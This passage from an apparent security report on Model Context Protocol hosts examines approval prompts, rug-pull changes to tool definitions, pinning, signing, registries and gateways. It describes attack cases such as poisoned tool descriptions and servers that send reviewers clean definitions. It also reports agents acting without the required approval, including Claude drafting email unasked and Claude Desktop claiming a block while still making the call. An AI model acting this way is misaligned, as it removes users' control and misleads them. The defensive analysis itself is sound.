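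All four hosts could also try to call a tool that no longer existed. If the user removed a server and then returned to an old conversation, the model might find the tool's name in the earlier messages and request it. The host passed the request on without checking it against the list of currently available tools, which is the simplest possible allow-list. The call then failed, which is harmless in itself.

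Claude Desktop was the only host that sometimes blocked a manipulated call, with a message that the request appeared to violate its usage policy. In other runs, it displayed the same message but made the call anyway, so a user would reasonably have believed that the call had been blocked.

By default, all four hosts asked the user to confirm each call, so the user could still reject a call despite these faults unless they had turned on automatic approval. But every host except Cline collapsed the details of a call by default. In an attack that changed the recipient of an email, the user saw that the email had gone out but not to whom.

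### What happens when a definition changes

Suppose the calendar server adds an optional `attachments` parameter to `create_event`. The tool's name stays the same, but the model can now send files to the server. *SchemaCaps* (2026), a November study, examined how current clients respond when a tool the user has already approved gains capabilities like this. None of the six clients whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked for approval again. For two others, the researchers could consult only the documentation, which describes no such check.

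The software examined includes the official MCP libraries for TypeScript and Python, both of which sent the widened call in tests. The TypeScript library reports a new tool list only if the developer has written code to receive it, and it doesn't compare the new list with the old one. The AI SDK from the web company Vercel also doesn't report changed tools by default. Developers can switch on a function that does, but they still have to decide how the application should respond.

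To detect changes, the security scanner mcp-scan kept a hash of each tool's description but not of its input schema, so version 0.4.2 gave no warning when a schema was widened.

The published guidance for several leading hosts leaves the user with much of the work:

- For Claude Desktop, the documentation describes approval for each tool but not what happens when an approved tool changes, according to *SchemaCaps*.
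- For Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to verify that they trust each server before connecting it, and offers a directory of connectors that it has reviewed. Both checks take place before the connection, so they can't cover text the server sends later.
- For its Duo coding assistant, GitLab requires users to approve every MCP tool again in each session by default. A changed definition therefore can't rely on an old approval for long. But users can skip these prompts by listing a tool's name in a settings file, or by approving all of a server's current and future tools at once. Neither setting records the definition that the user approved.
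- Cursor's fix for MCPoison covers the entry that launches a server, but the server can send new tool definitions without any change to that entry.

GitLab's default limits how long an approval lasts but doesn't detect changes to a tool's definition. The user gets the same request at the start of a session whether or not the definition has changed, and so has no particular reason to read it closely when it has.

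Pinning every definition in full would require many more approvals. For the existing tools it examined, *SchemaCaps* counted 2,004 new approvals if hosts pinned whole definitions and 1,197 if they pinned only the input schema. The other 807 came from changes to a description or title alone. The system it proposes accepts those changes without asking, so it interrupts users less but would let through a rug pull like the one in Microsoft's invoice example.

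Hosts can't use the public MCP registry, a shared catalogue of servers, to detect changed tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that the registry records versions of a server's entry but not of its tool definitions. Some other important changes are visible there. Among servers with more than one recorded version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier, and 4.2% had moved to a different network host. The registry has no way to notify people who have already installed a server of these changes.

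A new owner may also change a tool's definition. Li and Gao found 516 listings in four other registries that pointed to GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register, because the original owner had deleted or renamed the account. The new owner of such a name could supply a different server under the existing listing. Some users would receive it automatically, since a common way of starting a local server downloads the latest version each time.

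### Hosts that verify signatures

Nobody appears to have published a count of hosts that verify signed tool definitions. The three controls that Majeed and colleagues studied didn't include signing or pinning. In March 2026, Shen and colleagues wrote that servers normally send definitions without signatures and that hosts normally don't store hashes of the text they have accepted.

None of these studies identified a host in general use that verifies signatures on tool definitions. The closest case in production is Enclawed, which runs the scheme Metere describes in both its open-source edition and its edition for accredited environments. That scheme verifies servers but not the text of their tools. Companies may run private hosts that check signatures on definitions, but a survey of public code wouldn't find them.

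### Five commercial agents and 21 research proposals

Closed products are harder to examine because outsiders can't read their code. Michael and Roesner tested five of them as users in May and June 2026. They set up each agent with a new account, gave it access to a test mailbox or folder where the product allowed this, tried every available permission setting, and then tried to revoke the access.

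| Agent | Choice the user had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Always allow, needs approval or blocked, for each permission | Sometimes acted without asking under "needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Grant access to a folder when asked | Old sessions kept the access, and the app had no way to withdraw it |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve each action covered by a permission | Always asked, with no way to approve in advance |
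| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | Opened Gmail and took other actions without asking |
| Codex | Ask the user or use an automated reviewer | Reviewer off by default; once on, it covered every tool in the session |

The clearest contrast is between ChatGPT's two modes. In chat mode, the user had to approve every use of a connected mailbox, while in agent mode the agent could reach the same kind of mailbox through its browser without any approval. A user who had learned to expect prompts in chat mode would have had little warning that agent mode had none.

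The researchers reproduced Claude's unrequested email drafting at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A record in the browser showed that the program had marked the call as needing no approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Anthropic has since made an automated reviewer the default in most Claude apps, so the product may behave differently now.

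Counts based on settings or code can miss exceptions like this one. Anyone surveying Claude's menu would have recorded an approval control for every tool. The researchers found the exception only by running the agent and watching its calls.

Of the 21 proposals reviewed, 12 tried to reduce the user's effort, 11 had formal rules and 12 had consistent enforcement. The five commercial agents had few of these features. Users could usually choose only between fixed options. If they wanted fewer prompts, the main alternative was to let a model decide, and they couldn't inspect or adjust its decisions in detail.

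Most of the products let users edit permissions after setting them, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly did. Two of those six allowed changes only between sessions, which would be little help to someone who notices halfway through a long task that the agent has too much access. None of the proposals had a formal proof that its enforcement code worked correctly, so a company adopting one would still need to test whether the code blocks the calls its rules forbid.

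## Why adoption is uneven, and who should require the controls

MCP standardises the messages between host and server but leaves most of the host's behaviour to its developer. Majeed and colleagues call the application side "unspecified", and the Model Context Protocol overview says that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles". None of the surveys of hosts asked developers why they left a control out, so most other explanations for uneven adoption are inferences from the burden each control imposes and who benefits from it.

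### Which rules are binding

MCP treats "must" as a requirement and "should" as advice that a developer may set aside for a good reason, but only when the words appear in capitals. The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026, which often uses "client" or "application" for the host, has these rules on tools:

| Subject | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | There "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call | Should |
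| Prompts | Applications present "confirmation prompts to the user for operations" | Should |
| Tool inputs | Clients show them to the user before calling the server | Should |
| Logging | Clients log tool usage for audits | Should |
| Annotations | Clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers" | Must |

The overview states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool," but the lower-case "must" makes this a principle, not a binding requirement. A developer with a reason for skipping the prompt can therefore run every call without asking the user and still follow the standard. The same sentence appears in the previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), and in the draft of the overview from two weeks before the July release.

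The rule on annotations is binding but hard to check, because each host decides which servers it trusts and nobody outside the host can observe how it treats a server's annotations. The tool rules don't require a host to detect a changed description, and the listed fields of a tool definition don't include a signature.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Servers are no longer allowed to vary their tool lists between connections, although a list may still change over time or depend on the user's account permissions. This helps pinning, because a hash stored by one employee's host should match what a colleague with the same permissions receives. Servers should also list their tools in a fixed order, so that a hash of the whole list doesn't change just because the order did. A hostile server can ignore both rules. It could send a clean definition to a company reviewer's account and a poisoned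 one to everyone else, and the company would discover this only by comparing hashes across accounts.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also lists a new required field, `ttlMs`, which sets how many milliseconds a tool list stays fresh. The specification's example uses 300,000, or five minutes. A host that reuses its stored copy during that time gives the model the same text on every request, and it can compare hashes whenever it fetches a new list. But caching doesn't replace a pin, because the server chooses the value of `ttlMs` and the host may accept whatever text it fetches next.

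Requests to remote servers must now repeat the tool's name in an HTTP header, which is separate from the message body. Servers reject a request if the header and body don't match, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the release candidate. A company can therefore use a gateway, a program that relays traffic between its hosts and outside servers, to allow `create_event` and block `delete_event` without reading the body. The event's title and guests stay in the body. A server can specify that simple parameters be copied into headers too, but the specification advises against this for passwords and personal data, which a company would especially want to check.

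The revision also makes it easier for a server to request an answer from the user during a call. The server returns a result marked `input_required`, and the host shows the question and sends the call again with the answer. Supabase, a database company, runs its server without sessions and couldn't easily do this before. Its head of product, quoted in the Model Context Protocol release post, wants to use it to have users confirm queries that would delete data. This could stop an agent from deleting data the user wants to keep if the host displays the question, but it doesn't protect against a hostile server, which would not send the question.

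### Why publishers and hosts wait for each other

Signing has a coordination problem. A publisher that signs its tools has to manage keys and sign every update, but the signature protects only users whose hosts check it. Suppose signing costs the publisher *c*, would be worth *b* if every host checked signatures, and a share *h* of users have hosts that do. Signing then pays only if

h × b > c

If *b* is ten times *c*, the publisher needs one user in ten to have such a host. Hosts, in turn, depend on publishers to sign their tools. If a share *s* of tools are signed, a host that refuses unsigned tools loses the remaining 1 − *s*, and its users can switch to a competitor that accepts them. When *h* and *s* are both near zero, neither publishers nor hosts gain by moving first, even if everyone would be better off if signing were widespread.

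This is an inference, but it fits the fact that no host in general use is known to verify signed definitions. It also suggests that a popular host could begin by warning about unsigned tools for a year before refusing them. A company can avoid the problem altogether by reviewing definitions and signing them with its own key.

Few hosts pin definitions or ask for approval, likely because these controls interrupt people. The coordination problem doesn't explain it, because a host can do both without help from publishers. *SchemaCaps* found that pinning whole definitions would cause many more prompts. Most of the changes behind those prompts would presumably be harmless. Users notice each interruption but rarely learn when one has prevented an attack.

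In ordinary software, a package manager fixes the name of the file that lists a project's dependencies, so security scanners can find it. Developers can also pin a version or remove one that an advisory has flagged. Majeed and colleagues found no equivalent for MCP. Of the hosts they studied, 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file, but the most common name, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7% of those projects, and the next, `mcp_servers.json`, in 12.8%, so an auditing program can't rely on any one name. A shared lock file for tool definitions would also need an agreed name and format, and each host's developer would still have to write the code that enforces it.

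### What the official registry verifies

The official MCP Registry ties a server's name to the publisher's GitHub account or domain. To list a calendar server under a name based on `example.com`, the publisher has to prove control of that domain. This makes impersonation harder (case 1), as long as the user knows which domain belongs to the real company.

The identity check does not cover the text that reaches the model. A registry entry describes where to find a server, and the host later gets the tool definitions from the server itself. The owner of `example.com` could therefore add hidden instructions to `create_event` without changing the entry or failing the check. The registry could help detect such changes if it stored a hash of each definition.

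### Desktop apps, unattended runs and company plans

Approval suits a desktop app because the person who made the request is usually at the screen and can answer in seconds, while nobody is there to approve an overnight job's actions. Some developers may have left approval out for this reason, but Majeed and colleagues don't break down approval by type of project, so their count doesn't show how much of the gap this explains.

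MCP's optional Tasks extension lets a server pause a long job while it waits for a person's approval. According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), the server gives the host an identifier for the task, and the host checks on the task periodically. The host sends the person's answer when it has one, even if the connection dropped in the meantime. This works for a database migration that can wait until nine in the morning, but not for a task that has to finish overnight.

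On company plans, an administrator can set the rules for users. Jaiswal describes another extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that lets administrators grant access to servers through the company's login system. Employees are connected when they log in, without a separate authorisation prompt for each application. Individual plans have no administrator, so the vendor's default settings apply unless the user changes them.

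Differences between customers probably explain some of the differences in defaults. A vendor selling to individuals has a strong incentive to reduce interruptions, while a hospital or bank may need to show an auditor who approved an action. Anthropic's auto mode fits this pattern. It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans first, and organisations using Anthropic's health-privacy settings still start in Manual mode. But vendors seldom publish their reasons, and a company may also delay a new default to give its customers time to test it.

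### A requirement in the protocol

If the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required a control, developers could build it once and expect it to work everywhere. This is the reasoning behind Specification Enhancement Proposal 1763 (SEP-1763), which would add "interceptors", programs that check or change messages at set points. MCP's *Interceptors Charter* defines two types: validators, which pass or fail a message, and mutators, which change it.

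WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) explains the order in which interceptors run. Suppose an agent proposes a `create_event` call with a customer's phone number in the title. Before the call leaves the host, a mutator removes the number, and a validator then confirms that the message is safe to send. When a result comes back, validators check it before any mutator changes it for the host. A company could use the same validator with every host to check results for hostile instructions (case 5).

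At present, each of M hosts needs its own connection to each of N security products, or M × N connections in total. With a common interface, each host and each product would implement it once, for a total of M + N. Ten hosts and six products would need 16 implementations instead of 60 separate connections.

The proposal dates from November 2025. A working group formed on 21 April 2026, and its charter lists SEP-1763 as a draft with no target date. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design record from a project that builds such a gateway, the original proposal was closed the next day in favour of a revised version. On 26 November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's proposal index listed neither an interceptor framework nor a tool-signing scheme as accepted or final.

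If the maintainers accept the interceptor proposal, hosts will have a common way to run checks, but they may not be required to run any. The working group plans to produce extensions, which Model Context Protocol's *Extensions* describes as optional, so that developers can try new features "without forcing adoption across all implementations". The group's charter also excludes the internal workings of hosts from its scope.

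A binding rule on tool definitions is technically possible. The July revision already requires hosts that connect over HTTP to drop a tool if its definition breaks the rules for copying parameters into headers. A rule to drop tools with invalid signatures could work the same way, although it would have to allow unsigned tools for some time.

The objection to a protocol rule is much stronger for human approval than for signing. A server can't determine whether a person, an automated reviewer or nobody approved a call, because it receives the same `tools/call` message in each case. A universal approval rule would also stop unattended jobs and require a prompt that most testers in Anthropic's trial answered wrongly.

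### Host makers

Only the host has the user's request, the tool's definition and the proposed call in one place. Its developer can also protect every user with a single update. Cursor fixed MCPoison within two weeks of Check Point's report, without waiting for a new version of MCP. Companies that publish agent-building software could have a similar effect by turning on the approval options that are off by default in several SDKs.

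Host makers have always had these powers, yet most open-source hosts still don't ask for approval. A developer who adds prompts gets complaints and loses users, while users bear most of the losses from an attack. Companies that sell hosts also choose which tests of their own controls to publish. If action is left voluntary, host makers may therefore respond quickly to a publicised flaw but act slowly otherwise.

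### Administrators and gateways

An administrator can apply one policy to many hosts, including those whose makers have done little, and knows which of the company's data are sensitive. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, sets out how a gateway would enforce such a policy. Suppose an agent proposes `share_calendar`, which the administrator has marked as sensitive. The gateway makes these checks in order:

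1. If the tool is on the deny list, the gateway blocks the call.
2. If there is an allow-list and the tool isn't on it, the gateway blocks the call.
3. Because the tool is sensitive, the gateway requests approval. It blocks the call if the answer is no or hasn't arrived, or if the administrator hasn't set up a way to ask.
4. If the agent has used up its permitted number of calls, the gateway blocks the call.
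5. Otherwise, the gateway sends the call to the server.

The second step, unlike the third, does not fail safely. An empty allow-list permits every tool, so an administrator who forgets to fill it in gets no protection from it. That default conflicts with the draft's own principle that unknown agents have no access until somebody grants it.

A separate scanner checks tool definitions before agents can use the tools. It stores separate hashes of each tool's description and schema, and reports a critical threat if either changes. This check would catch the rug pull in Microsoft's finance example, but not a changed title or annotation. The scanner must also flag any tool whose name is within two letters of a tool on another server. Taken literally, this rule would flag `create_event` if two legitimate calendar servers both offered it.

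The draft also includes message signatures, but they don't identify a tool's publisher. The sender and receiver share one secret key, so a valid signature shows only that someone with the key produced the message and that nobody without the key has altered it.

A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it. An agent's built-in shell doesn't use MCP, and a local server can exchange messages with the host without using the network. The company would have to control these routes through the host's managed settings or a sandbox. The gateway also usually lacks the user's original request, so it can't check whether the user wanted the calendar shared. People who use agents at home have no administrator to run a gateway.

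The US National Security Agency also gives much of the work to organisations. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance released on 20 May, tells them to "move beyond the suggestions mentioned in the protocol". Its advice includes:

- running tools in sandboxes with only the access they need
- filtering outgoing connections
- logging each call with its exact parameters
- signing messages and giving them an expiry time
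- keeping an inventory of servers and scanning the network for unauthorised ones.

The guidance criticises "poor approval workflows", in which a server that users already trust can gain new abilities or reach new data without a new prompt. Its advice on signatures covers messages, so following it wouldn't by itself reveal a changed tool definition. The agency also warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature and that organisations should use them with caution, especially for sensitive data, which weakens the case for relying on a gateway alone.

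The NSA's guidance describes MCP's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", and calls for clearer protocol specifications as well as better practice by organisations. The guidance isn't binding and predates the July revision of the protocol, but its central criticism still applies because that revision only recommends human approval.

### Users' own policies

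Only the user can say what a particular task allows. An administrator can prohibit sharing calendars outside the company, but doesn't know that today's request covers only one dentist's appointment and not a check-up. The best evidence for letting users set these limits is Yang and colleagues' finding that stating a task's scope kept agents within it.

But the researchers supplied perfect scope statements, and in Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules got less protection than those who approved every action. Users also can't write a rule that their host doesn't support, or check a signature that their host ignores. Having users state the limits of a task when they request it seems more realistic than making them responsible for a permanent security policy.

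Each group can therefore take on the controls that suit what it knows. Host makers have the strongest reason to add pinning and informative prompts now, because they can do so without anyone's permission. Administrators are better placed to restrict servers, data and network access. The protocol's maintainers could require behaviour that an outside test can observe. This may include more than the phrase "cannot enforce" in the overview implies.

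### Evidence that would decide between these views

MCP already has a suite of conformance tests, which check whether software follows the specification. Since the July revision, a proposal to change the core standard can't become final until the suite includes a matching test. The suite also scores official SDKs, and the Model Context Protocol blog reports that the Ruby SDK passed 100% of the tests. An application built with that SDK may still run tools without asking the user, because approval is part of the application.

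Testers could extend this approach to hosts by connecting a host to a test server and using a scripted model that always proposes `create_event`. If nobody answers the prompt and the server still receives `tools/call`, the host doesn't wait for approval. The testers would then approve the tool permanently, change its description and have the model propose the call again. If the call arrives without a new prompt, the host doesn't compare the new definition with the approved one. Neither test requires the host's code, so both would work on closed-source products.

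If most hosts began to pass the tests after the results were published, public pressure on host makers might be enough. If they passed only after the specification changed the relevant "should" to "must", the case for a protocol rule would be stronger. The tests wouldn't show whether the prompts were clear or whether anyone read them.

A regular count of signed tools would test the coordination explanation. Every few months, researchers could connect to a random sample of servers in the registry and record how many tool definitions had valid signatures and how many hosts checked them. If signing rose sharply after one large host began to require it, that would suggest publishers had been waiting for demand. If signing rose after it became easier, without any new requirement, the effort involved was probably the main obstacle.

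To decide how far to rely on a gateway, a company would need to measure what share of its agents' actions pass through it. A gateway that handles nearly all of them could enforce most of the policy, but if many actions go through local servers and built-in tools, the company still depends on the host. Policies written by users need to be tested in a trial where people define the scope of their own tasks and their mistakes and omissions are left in.
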